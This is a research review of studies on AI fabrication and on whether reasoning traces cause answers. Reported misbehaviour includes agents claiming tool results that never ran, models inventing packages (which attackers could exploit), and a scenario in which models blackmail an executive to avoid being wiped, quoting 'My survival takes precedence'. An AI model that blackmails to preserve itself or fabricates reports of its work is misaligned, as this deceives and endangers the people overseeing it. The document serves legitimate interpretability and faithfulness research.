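| | Prompt implies an image | Prompt says the image is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an answer | Mirage mode | Not tested |
| Asks for a guess | Not tested | Guess mode |

If accuracy fell when the prompt said the image was missing but still asked for an ordinary answer, that would support the presumption as the explanation. If accuracy fell when the prompt asked for a guess but still implied there was an image, that would support caution as the explanation.

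The modes also differ in whether they request a written reason, which could affect accuracy by itself. The added text also makes the questions look less like the published benchmark, which the model may have seen in training. That resemblance could matter, because mentioning a benchmark's name raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. However, the ordinary prompts for these benchmarks required the model to choose exactly one option, which left little room for the simplest kind of caution, not answering.

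The line about attachments is better evidence for the presumption. Asadi and colleagues found that models acknowledged missing images more often in ordinary chat products than when developers sent the questions directly. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this difference. For questions sent directly, it also sharply raised the mirage rate, which is how often models described an image that wasn't there. No version included an image, so the false statement about one caused these changes. But Asadi and colleagues measured the effect on whether the model described an image, not on which answer it gave.

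The study counts fabrications and also measures the effects of removing images and of falsely stating that one is attached. It doesn't measure how the invented details affected the models' answers. To measure this, an experimenter would have to change the features a model described, say from branching fibres to filtering units, and see whether the answer changed from heart to kidney. Asadi and colleagues accept that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

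OpenAI had run a missing-image test on earlier models. Hetzscholdt reports in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, gave confident answers about removed images 86.7% of the time, and that GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The essay credits Claude as its writer and gives few details of the test, so these figures warrant some caution. GPT-5's 9% is far below the rates Asadi and colleagues found. If it is right, differences in questions and prompts probably explain much of the gap. As described, the OpenAI test measured only how often models answered.

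### Answers about tools that never ran

A model can also report the result of a tool that never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 older agents, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The model was supposed to write a line requesting a tool, wait for the *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools) to return the result, and later write a line with its final answer. But nothing made the model stop after the request. If it went straight on to a final answer, the harness accepted the answer and ended the episode without running the tool.

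An agent asked about the weather in Mumbai might write a tool request and then, without waiting for a result, write "The weather tool reports 31°C." Gurram found 469 episodes in which a proprietary model never ran a tool, and in 462 of them the model had written a request and a final answer together. The missing result can't have affected the answer, but the written request could have. Gurram didn't test whether it did.

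The share of episodes with a fabricated result ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an open model. These are minimum estimates, because the automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge identified. The rates depend on the harness as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of episodes here but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The two setups differ in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing stop caused the gap.

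In the same study, Gurram tested causation by replacing a real tool result. After a model wrote its first tool request, the software changed one detail before running it, so that an agent asked about the weather in London, for example, received Manchester's. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with the same model and task, this change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 157 of the 286 pairs where a correct answer became wrong, the agent never repeated the request with the right detail. The agents' answers therefore depended on what their tools returned.

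Gemini 2.0 Flash was hardly affected, with a rise of 0.6 points. It ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and already gave wrong answers in 95% of the unaltered ones, although an earlier analysis of the same data had credited it with rejecting 95% of the altered requests. If a model's answer stays the same after a tool's result is replaced, the model may simply never have used the tool.

The estimated effect also depends on the scoring method. It was only 2.5 points when three language models judged the same pairs against brief task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Those descriptions don't give the correct temperature, so the judges couldn't check answers against it.

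This test measures the effect of a real but wrong tool result. For fabricated results, Gurram measured only how often they occur and how the episodes ended. Testing their effect would require removing an invented temperature from an agent's text and checking whether the agent's later advice changed.

### Tools that return nothing usable

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool for an exact value, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool ran each time but never returned a usable result. In the main condition, the system prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. They excluded questions that the tool couldn't have answered even when working, which left 688 questions.

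In 14.1% of cases the model either presented a value the result didn't support or declined for a false reason. Almost everything depended on how the failure appeared in the input. When the tool returned an error status, the rate was zero. When it returned a success status with no usable value, the rates were:

- 45.3% when a marker showed that the value had been redacted
- 23.3% when the value was garbled
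- 18.6% when it was out of date or unavailable
- 14.0% when the needed field was missing
- 8.1% when the result was empty
- 3.5% when the text broke off before the value

These figures include answers such as "The current balance is #Zx!!" as fabrications, because the model repeats garbled text as if it were the balance. The high rates for redacted and garbled values may therefore include many answers in which the model invented nothing.

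The tool never supplied the value, but the model's answer varied with the information about the failure in its input. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model fabricates largely because it has to infer a failure that is not stated in its input. However, the error and success messages differed in more than their status. The fairest comparison is between a timeout and an empty result, since neither contains anything to copy, and they differed by only eight points. Returning the same empty result under each status would better isolate the effect of status.

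A few of the model's false statements were about why it couldn't answer. An example is "I am not able to access account balances" from a model whose tool for looking up balances has just returned garbled text. The restriction it cites doesn't exist. Such refusals made up less than 2% of responses, and the study didn't test whether a presumed restriction contributed to them.

Sethi and colleagues also changed the prompt to require the model to write a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, and the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Out of 688 questions, 92 responses improved and one got worse. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a named way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. They attribute the improvement to giving the model something to write other than an answer. But the successful instruction also listed kinds of failure to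 look for, including errors, empty results, redactions and unreadable text. These closely match the kinds in the test, so the list could explain some of the improvement.

The status line is a written claim about the tool's result, and it comes early enough to affect the answer. More than 99% of responses that declared a failure went on to report it honestly, while nearly half of those that left out the line contained a fabrication. The model generated or omitted the line on its own, so this is only an association. To test the line's effect, researchers would have to insert "OK" after a failed result in some runs and "FAILED" after the same result in others, then compare the answers.

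### Packages and files that don't exist

Programmers build on *packages*, which are collections of code that other people have published. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests, many of which named a nonexistent package, and 91 similar requests that were possible. Some possible requests differed from an impossible one only in naming a real package instead of an invented one. The models produced ungrounded code in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. They wrongly refused a possible request only once in 1,547 responses.

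Sixteen of the 17 models wrote instructions for an invented package called dotenv-vault-lite. Another model claimed that a nonexistent package came from Microsoft, which a user might take as a reason to trust it. An attacker could publish malicious code under such a name and wait for someone to install it.

How a name looked mattered more than whether the package existed. Models caught 86% of misspelled names of real packages, but fabricated details for 94% of invented names with ordinary spelling. The models were given only the request, so a package's existence could affect their answers only through what the training data contained about it, while a misspelling was visible in the request itself. The study measured how often models fabricated details, but didn't test whether an invented detail, such as the link to Microsoft, affected the code that followed.

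Coding agents run their own commands, and the results can show that something is missing. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 recorded attempts by SWE-agent, a coding agent, to fix software problems. In 1,931 of them (43.9%), at least one command relied on something absent from the agent's workspace, such as a file. Missing or wrong file locations accounted for 43% of these commands, and missing Python packages or names within them for 42%.

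These commands seldom state a reason, but the agent still treats a claim as true when it issues one, much as Cummins's chess program did when it stored a description as the current position. For example, one agent treated "env" as part of a package by trying to import it, but the package offered only "Env".

The bad commands occurred in 46.6% of failed attempts and 32.3% of successful ones, though harder problems could explain both the commands and the failures. The overall figure of 43.9% depends on the sample, which contained four times as many failed attempts as successful ones. Agents that recovered typically needed three more steps. The missing file or package affected these agents through an error message, similar to the empty search in the case of the warehouse agent and its fridge.

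Shan and colleagues also built a program that checks commands before they run and warns the agent about anything missing. With these warnings, agents corrected 95% of the bad commands in a controlled test and 97.8% in live use. The warnings changed the agent's information about the workspace but not the workspace itself, so the corrections suggest that the false assumption was shaping the command. But a warning also signals that the command is wrong, and an agent might reconsider for that reason alone. A warning that didn't identify the missing item would be a useful control.

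### How reasoning training affects calls to missing tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training models to reason makes them more likely to invent tools. They were motivated partly by reports that o3 hallucinated more despite its stronger reasoning. They collected 296 tools and wrote a question for each that a model could answer only by using that tool. They gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted it as a hallucination if the model invented a tool or tried to use the irrelevant one.

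Some of the models went through *reinforcement learning*, training that rewards successful outputs. The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucinated tool.

| Model | No tools | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before the extra training | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 4.1 / 5.4 | 36.2 / 56.8 |
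| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 5.1 / 8.8 | 46.6 / 50.7 |

The two training methods used the same data, rewards and settings and differed only in whether the model had to write its reasoning first. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is closely associated with the increase. Training on school maths problems, which involved no tools, also raised the rates. The model still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before, so a general loss of that ability doesn't explain the result.

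However, the trained model that reasoned first was also much better at the training task, earning a reward of 0.45 compared with the other's 0.28. It may have invented more tools because it had learned more thoroughly that calling tools earns reward, and the reasoning may mainly have helped it learn this.

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model avoids that problem, and it produced smaller effects. The rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is about four of 296 responses, which could easily be chance. Only Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool showed a large increase, of about 20 points. The results are good evidence that this kind of training can greatly increase tool hallucination, but weaker evidence that writing out reasoning does so in a model that has already been trained.

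The study measured what affects the rate of fabrication, not how a fabricated tool affects what the model does next. A reasoning trace might contain "I have a tool for checking the time" just before the model calls that tool. Switching off reasoning removes the whole trace, so it can't show whether that sentence led to the call.

### Correct answers with misplaced citations

A cited document usually exists but may not contain the evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging about 41 pages. Each model had to answer and mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that supported its answer. The researchers scored answer quality and separately counted how often both the answer and the marked location were right.

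| Model | Answer quality (out of 100) | Answer and citation both right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The two columns use different kinds of scores, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of correct answers with wrong citations. Still, the three models gave answers of nearly equal quality but differed greatly in how well they located the evidence.

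When Qwen3.6-Plus gave a good answer but marked the wrong place in the document, it had probably used the right passage rather than answered without the document. Ma and colleagues had discarded any question that another Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-235B, could answer with no document. Qwen3.6-Plus might know more than that model, but general knowledge is unlikely to account for so many good answers about particular PDFs.

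The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports results that fit this explanation. Qwen3-VL-235B found the right page in just under 58% of cases, but got both the answer and the exact location right in only 22.5%. Giving models only the relevant pages or the right document raised scores, by more than 13 points for one small model, so finding the right location is a separate difficulty.

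When they built the benchmark, Ma and colleagues hid one paragraph, table or figure at a time from a strong model, and labelled an item crucial if the model could no longer answer correctly. They dropped any question for which no single item was crucial, which excludes cases in which two passages each give the answer. The labels show what that strong model needed, and they didn't repeat the removal for each of the 20 models. For those models, the study measures how often citations are misplaced, not whether the cited passage affected the answer.

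### Removing or swapping the cited passage

A correct citation doesn't prove that the model used the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a model that recalls an answer from its training and then cites a document that happens to agree. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats an estimate from earlier research that up to 57% of citations may be added in this way.

The same work measures a document's influence by comparing how likely the model is to make a claim with and without it:

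influence = Pr(claim | document present) − Pr(claim | document removed)

Suppose a model states that a company was founded in 1998 and cites a page on the company's website. If the probability of "1998" is 0.95 with the page and 0.90 without it, the page adds only 0.05, and the model would probably have written the same year anyway. If the probability falls to 0.10 without the page, the page accounts for most of the original 0.95. A second page with the same date would hide this effect, because the model could still get the year from that page after the first was removed.

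*Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value in the retrieved passages instead of removing the document. For example, the experimenter changes the year 1998 to 2003 everywhere in the passages, including their titles, and runs the model again. An answer of 2003 counts as coming from the documents, and an answer of 1998 as coming from memory. The experimenter discards answers that give both years or neither, and excludes cases where the question itself contains the year.

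Replacing a document shows which source the model follows when the document and its memory disagree. In the original run they agreed, and either might have been enough to produce the answer. Suppose both gave 1998, and the document is then changed to say 2003. If the model answers 2003, it can take the year from the document, but it might still have answered 1998 in the original run without the document. If it answers 1998, it may have used the document in the original run and fallen back on memory only when the new date seemed implausible. Running the model with the document removed as well as altered would help to tell these cases apart.

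*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested EF-8B, a model that reads news articles and estimates the probability of future events. The researchers removed one article at a time and measured how much the forecast and the written reasoning changed, for a total of 1,303 comparisons. They also reran the unaltered prompts to measure chance variation. If the reasoning reflected which articles mattered, removing an influential article should have changed both the forecast and the reasoning. The two changes were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215, where 1 would mean that larger changes in one always went with larger changes in the other.

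The reasoning was therefore a poor guide to which articles moved the forecast. However, the measure of change in the reasoning was crude. It compared words and sequences of characters, so a paraphrase could look like a large change, while replacing "likely" with "unlikely" would look like a small one. A better measure would record whether the reasoning's claims had changed. Unlike most of the studies of tools and images, this one estimates what the cited material caused. But the articles were real, and removing one changes both what the model reads and what it writes, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the article from the effect of the sentence that cites it.

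## Editing, removing and resampling the stated reason

An experimenter can test a written reason separately from the document it cites by changing only the reasoning trace and keeping the prompt, documents and tools the same.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. The paper predates the release of models trained specifically to reason at length. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. An unchanged answer suggested that the model hadn't needed the missing or corrupted text. The results varied widely between tasks, and on some the model mostly gave the same answer despite the changes.

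Both tests are imprecise. Truncation removes every later step, so it can't show whether a particular reason mattered. If the model gives the same answer after half of its reasoning, it may already have written everything it needed. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have noticed and corrected it.

### Injecting a decision along with a reason

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for 50 lists of five items, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose questions for which one item almost always appeared, as Einstein does on that list. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning trace, ruling the item out and giving a reason, a method they call Thought Injection. The model continued reasoning from there and answered.

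One version gave an absurd reason: "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN. I HATE HUMAN. NO Einstein." The other gave a plausible reason, that pseudo-scientific groups and propagandists had used Einstein's name. Each model answered each question 100 times with each version and 100 times with neither, for 45,000 answers in total. The table shows the percentage of answers that included the expected item.

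| Model | No injection | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

The injected text lowered the rate by 56 to 93 percentage points, so the contents of the trace can clearly change the answer. The size of the effect is less certain for Qwen3-8B because two of the paper's figures conflict. The appendix gives a median fall of 58 points with plausible reasons, across 46 questions. That median limits the average fall over all 50 questions to about 81 points, but the table implies 86.

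The results don't show that the *reasons* had any effect, because the injected text also contained a decision, "NO Einstein", which the model can follow without using the reason. The absurd reason probably had little effect. Hatred of humans, applied consistently, would rule out every scientist, yet the models dropped the named item and still produced a list. In the two Qwen models, injections with absurd and plausible reasons were also about equally effective.

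DeepSeek-R1 did respond differently to the two versions, but the absurd one was more effective. The wording of the decision could explain this, since the absurd version said "must" and repeated the ban, while the plausible version said only "should". In a smaller check with lists of three, five and eight items, the absurd version was more effective at every length.

The text may have worked simply as an instruction. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues put a similar ban on Abraham Lincoln in the user's prompt, the system prompt or the reasoning trace, and Lincoln was missing from the list of presidents each time. (When they asked models about missing items, the models seldom gave the injected reason.)

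To isolate the reason, an experimenter would have to vary it separately from the decision:

| Claim added to the trace | No decision added | "I should leave Einstein out" added |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original trace | Decision alone |
| "Einstein published all his work before 1900." | Relevant false reason alone | Decision with a relevant false reason |
| "Einstein published all his work in Italian." | Irrelevant falsehood alone | Decision with an irrelevant falsehood |

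Both claims are false, but only the one about dates would disqualify Einstein from a list of 20th-century scientists if it were true. If that claim removed him and the claim about Italian didn't, the content of a false reason would have changed the answer. If the decision removed him equally often with either claim or neither, the reason would have added nothing. The decision in this test should be mild, because a ban that already removes Einstein from 93% of lists leaves little room for a reason to have further effect.

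### Resampling from one sentence onward

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used a method that doesn't require writing any text for the model. They argue that a single trace is a poor guide to causes, because the model could have written many others from the same prompt. To measure the importance of a sentence Sᵢ, they:

1. Keep the trace up to that sentence and delete the rest.
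2. Let the model write a new continuation 100 times.
3. Select the continuations whose next sentence, Tᵢ, differs in meaning from Sᵢ, according to software that scores similarity.
4. Compare their outcomes with those of runs that continue from the original sentence.

The difference between the two sets of outcomes is the sentence's importance:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) gives the probability of each outcome with the original sentence, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) gives the probabilities when a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

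D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)]

For example, if blackmail is 50% likely with the original sentence and 90% likely with the replacement, the divergence is about 0.37. If blackmail is only 53% likely with the replacement, the divergence is about 0.002. The divergence doesn't show whether the original sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

Resampling avoids much of the problem of hidden common causes. Every continuation starts from the same text, and therefore the same internal state, so the runs differ only in the randomly sampled words. If the outcomes differ, something the model wrote after that point caused the difference. But if the model's state before the sentence already favours an outcome, it does so in every run. A low score therefore means that the sentence added little to what came before it. The same consideration could still have affected the model in another form.

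Models often return to an idea after an experimenter removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure *resilience*. They resample from the removed sentence, look for the most similar sentence anywhere in the new text, cut the trace there, and resample again. The score is the number of rounds before the idea stops coming back. Their stricter measure of importance uses only the runs in which it never returns:

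importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The stricter score deals with the weakness in Khanzadeh's test, where the agent could restate the premise the experimenter had altered. However, it selects runs by what the model wrote later, which may reflect where the run was already heading. For instance, a trace that was already moving towards accepting a shutdown would be less likely to mention survival again. The score can therefore include differences that the missing sentence didn't cause.

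### Statements about survival and decisions to blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario adapted from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study. The model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant, and reads emails showing that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces from each of four open models, all ending in blackmail. A judge model sorted the resampled outcomes into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

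Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect. They had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would shift the probability of each by two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. The simpler measure had given every category roughly equal importance, so the difference appeared only when the content was absent from the rest of the trace.

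Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to post-hoc rationalisations than to causes. They call this a null finding and accept that it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation is at work inside the models. The prompt directed the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so a concern with survival could have come from the prompt even in runs where the model never stated it.

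The result for plans has the same problem as the injected ban on Einstein. A sentence proposing to threaten Kyle with exposure already contains the decision that the experiment measures. Runs without such a plan will also include many that would have ended differently anyway. We should expect plans to matter, but their importance doesn't show which considerations led to them.

The result for statements about survival also does not carry over to invented facts. Most of those statements are about what the model values, whereas "the boards are in a fridge" is about where something is. An agent that values its survival could still choose among many plans, but a claim about a location determines where to search. The blackmail traces contained some factual claims, such as that Kyle's affair gave Alex leverage over him, and Macar and colleagues report that these had more effect than statements about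 survival. But the affair was real within the scenario, and the emails describing it stayed in the prompt.

Another of their experiments measured the effects of factual sentences more directly. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers generated hundreds of traces for each of eight résumés, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A group's effect was the average change in the chance of an interview:

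effect = P(yes | text including the sentence) − P(yes | text before the sentence)

For one candidate, the sentence "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance by 5.9 points. For another, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview him raised it by 7.5 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had a tiny effect. Although 99% of the traces containing it ended in a no, the earlier text had already determined that answer.

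Small effects in this experiment aren't reliable. For one résumé, two groups of almost identical sentences listing the candidate's skills had effects of −1.9 and +3.7 points. The difference could come from where the sentences occurred in the traces, or from chance.

### Reasoning that keeps the effect of a removed hint

Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning written with a hint present could still affect answers after the hint was removed from the question. Macar and colleagues examined where in the reasoning trace this effect builds up. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B exam questions with a statement that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the statement made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

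They then transplanted the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and recorded its answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted text grew longer, usually gradually rather than because of any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint.

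The hint was no longer in the prompt, so it could have influenced the new answers only through the transplanted text. Deleting the sentences of that text one at a time might show that none of them mattered much, although together they favoured a wrong answer. A stated reason can similarly be part of a line of argument that matters as a whole.

Macar and colleagues used only traces that had ended in the hinted answer, which probably exaggerates the hint's contribution. Text that leads to a wrong answer would probably make that answer more likely even if the model had written it without a hint. Transplanting unhinted traces that happened to end in the same wrong answers would show how much of the effect was due to the hint.

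### Inserting fabricated theorems

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came closer to the case of an invented fact. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. They interrupted each correct trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven edits. For one of these, another language model wrote a false mathematical statement that looked useful for the problem. The original model then continued from the altered trace eight times, and the researchers counted it as recovering if at least five of the answers were correct.

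One problem was to find a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original. The false statement was that nine times *any* two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right," and returned to the equation given in the problem.

Most models recovered almost every time, whichever edit the researchers made. Edits near the start of a trace did more damage, and the smallest model recovered least often. The researchers also inserted several wrong reasoning steps into logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between one wrong step and the next. The results show how much the models differed, though this test isn't quite the same as adding a false theorem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

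| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The edits may not have caused all of the smallest model's errors. It had solved every problem before, but a weak model can solve some problems by luck and fail them the next time.

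The false theorem made the reasoning 11% to 21% longer in seven of the nine models, while adding a correct step from another model changed the length by less than 10%. The theorem's content therefore seems to have affected what the models wrote next, although they usually still reached the right answer. The longer reasoning may be why they recovered. Because the experiment let the models finish their reasoning, it can't show what they would have answered immediately after reading the theorem.

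These conditions also made a falsehood easier to notice. The problem and the earlier correct steps remained in the input, and a claim about all two-digit numbers is easy to test on a single number. A model that invents clause 14 can likewise check the lease, but the warehouse agent's input didn't include the location of the boards until the agent ran a query. A false claim that the model can't check might have a much greater effect.

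Paraphrasing the whole trace up to the interruption caused the most consistent fall in accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the trace's meaning. GPT-5.1 judged the paraphrases equivalent to the originals in 92% to 98% of the cases it checked. But the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. About 8% of their later sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15% in ordinary traces, and several models wrote much less. A changed answer after a paraphrase is weak evidence that a model depends on exact words, because the paraphrase may have removed hesitations that would have led the model to check its work.

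### Resistance to correction

A model that can reject a false statement inserted by someone else may still keep a false statement of its own. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*. They asked questions about Requests for Comments, the documents that set out how internet protocols work, because the subject was limited enough for them to check every claim. In one set, they embedded about three false statements in each question. Of the answers to 863 such questions, 484 met their criteria for hallucination and only 92 met their criteria for rejecting the errors.

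In the hallucinated cases, they traced what happened to each false claim in the reasoning:

| Source of the false claim | Adopted | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 25.9% | 28.9% | 45.1% |
| The model's own reasoning | 56.0% | 34.2% | 9.6% |

The models adopted their own false claims about twice as often as those in the question. In some traces, the model identified an error in the question but then invented further facts to support what the question said. This is the best evidence so far on facts that models make up as they go along, and it suggests that these facts are more than passing remarks. However, the claims were not randomly assigned to traces, so the model's own false claims may have concerned harder matters or fitted better with what it was going to say anyway. High adoption rates also aren't specific to wrong answers. In a comparison group of correct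 answers to questions without embedded errors, Lu and colleagues found that the models adopted 73.7% of their own false claims, an even larger share, although the traces averaged less than one such claim each.

When Lu and colleagues edited a model's reasoning to correct a hallucination, the final outcome reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Even when they corrected the error where it began, the reasoning often returned to its flawed course, which they call "chain disloyalty".

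This is consistent with the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found, because the two studies started from opposite kinds of question. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that the models had solved, while Lu and colleagues used questions on which the models had hallucinated. In both studies, most edits, whether they introduced a false theorem or a correction, did not change the answer the model would otherwise have given.

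The answer may have stayed the same because it had other support, such as the original false statement in the question. The false reason could therefore have affected the original answer despite the low reversal rate. Removing every statement of the claim, as Macar and colleagues' stricter measure tries to do, would be a fairer test.

Older models may be less able to return to their original reasoning after a step is altered, since a model can't correct an error it misses. Khanzadeh altered steps in the reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o, which OpenAI hadn't trained to reason at length, and many of its maths answers changed. In a test by von Recum and colleagues, GPT-4 located mistakes in multistep arithmetic 44% of the time, compared with 90% for QwQ-32B.

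Words such as "wait" don't reliably show that a model is correcting itself. Von Recum and colleagues found slightly more doubt in traces that reached the right answer. But Lu and colleagues found that hesitation words such as "but wait" were about twice as common in hallucinations about facts the models had probably seen in training as in correct cases. Hard questions may produce both more hesitation and more errors. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after false facts in logic problems, recovery improved by at most about one percentage point, although most models had little room to improve.

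### Driving decisions that follow false text

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model whose reasoning traces had a much stronger effect on its answers. The researchers, who work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained the model on the company's own driving data. In one task, the model receives camera images from an underground car park, writes a short analysis, and then decides where to go.

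Replacing the model's reasoning trace with a fixed one that didn't match the scene, while keeping the camera images the same, lowered its F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) from 72.1 to 11.8. Randomly inverting the direction words in the model's own trace lowered the score to 16.8. The images still contained the correct information, but the model mostly followed the text.

Lin and colleagues infer that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and not surface wording. The test doesn't establish this, because their sample traces end with a line headed "Decision" that gives a direction, such as a right turn, and the answer then repeats it. A model that only copied the last direction it read would produce the same results. As with Thought Injection, the edit changed the decision along with any reasons for it.

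Their data also include improved traces that describe the signs and permitted turns. The example they give has no decision line, so traces like it could be used to separate the effect of an invented fact from the effect of a stated decision. An experimenter could replace a right-turn exit sign in the trace with a nonexistent left-turn sign and leave the image unchanged. If the car then turned left, the invented sign would have affected the decision even though the trace didn't include that decision.

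The effect also depended on the task. When the model had to plot a path towards a target such as a parked car, the mismatched trace increased its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Those answers consist largely of coordinates, which the model can't copy from a sentence about which way to steer.

Training affected how much the model relied on its trace, too. Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the same number of padding tokens and measured the change in the probability of the correct decision:

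c_r = log p(decision | image, instruction, reasoning) − log p(decision | image, instruction, padding)

The average was 1.81 for the model that always reasoned first. With natural logarithms, that makes the correct decision about six times as likely with the reasoning as with padding. For a model that had seen the decision first in half of its training examples, the average was 0.31, or about 1.4 times as likely. When both models reasoned first, their F1 scores were almost the same, at 72.1 and 71.7. Two models can therefore write similar reasons and decide about equally well while depending on those reasons to very different degrees.

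### Whether handwritten edits understate a reason's effect

Macar and colleagues think many experiments underestimate the influence of reasoning because they use *off-policy* edits, text the model wouldn't plausibly have written at that point. They compared such edits with *on-policy* edits, made by resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns, a pause or other reasons to reconsider.

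Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in other contexts had effects close to zero. On-policy sentences, which the model generates in the same context, had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Choosing off-policy sentences using the model's own word probabilities didn't make their effects as large. Macar and colleagues conclude that models often ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit their reasoning.

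Thought Injection is hard to reconcile with a general rule that off-policy edits are weak. The three models would be unlikely to write that they hated humans while listing great scientists, but inserting that text removed the expected item from most answers. The fixed, mismatched trace in the driving experiment was also off-policy, and it did even more damage.

The content of the inserted text probably explains much of this difference. The injected ban named an item and stated what to do with it, and the driving traces named a direction. The off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario included "But I'm not sure," which doesn't specify what the model is unsure of or what it should do instead, so a model could continue with its plan without contradicting it.

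The on-policy sentences may also have had more specific content. In one example, the model had speculated that another character might have Kyle's passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." This sentence casts doubt on a particular claim, which alone could give it more effect than "But I'm not sure." A fairer comparison would take an on-policy sentence, rewrite it by hand with the same meaning, and test both versions at the same point.

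The model's immediate reactions to handwritten and resampled sentences differed less than the final outcomes did. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences led to a visible change of plan 64.7% of the time and resampled ones 67.4%, although the model ignored handwritten ones about twice as often. On maths problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones, 64.7% compared with 55.1%. Macar and colleagues accept that the advantage of resampled (on-policy) edits may depend on the subject.

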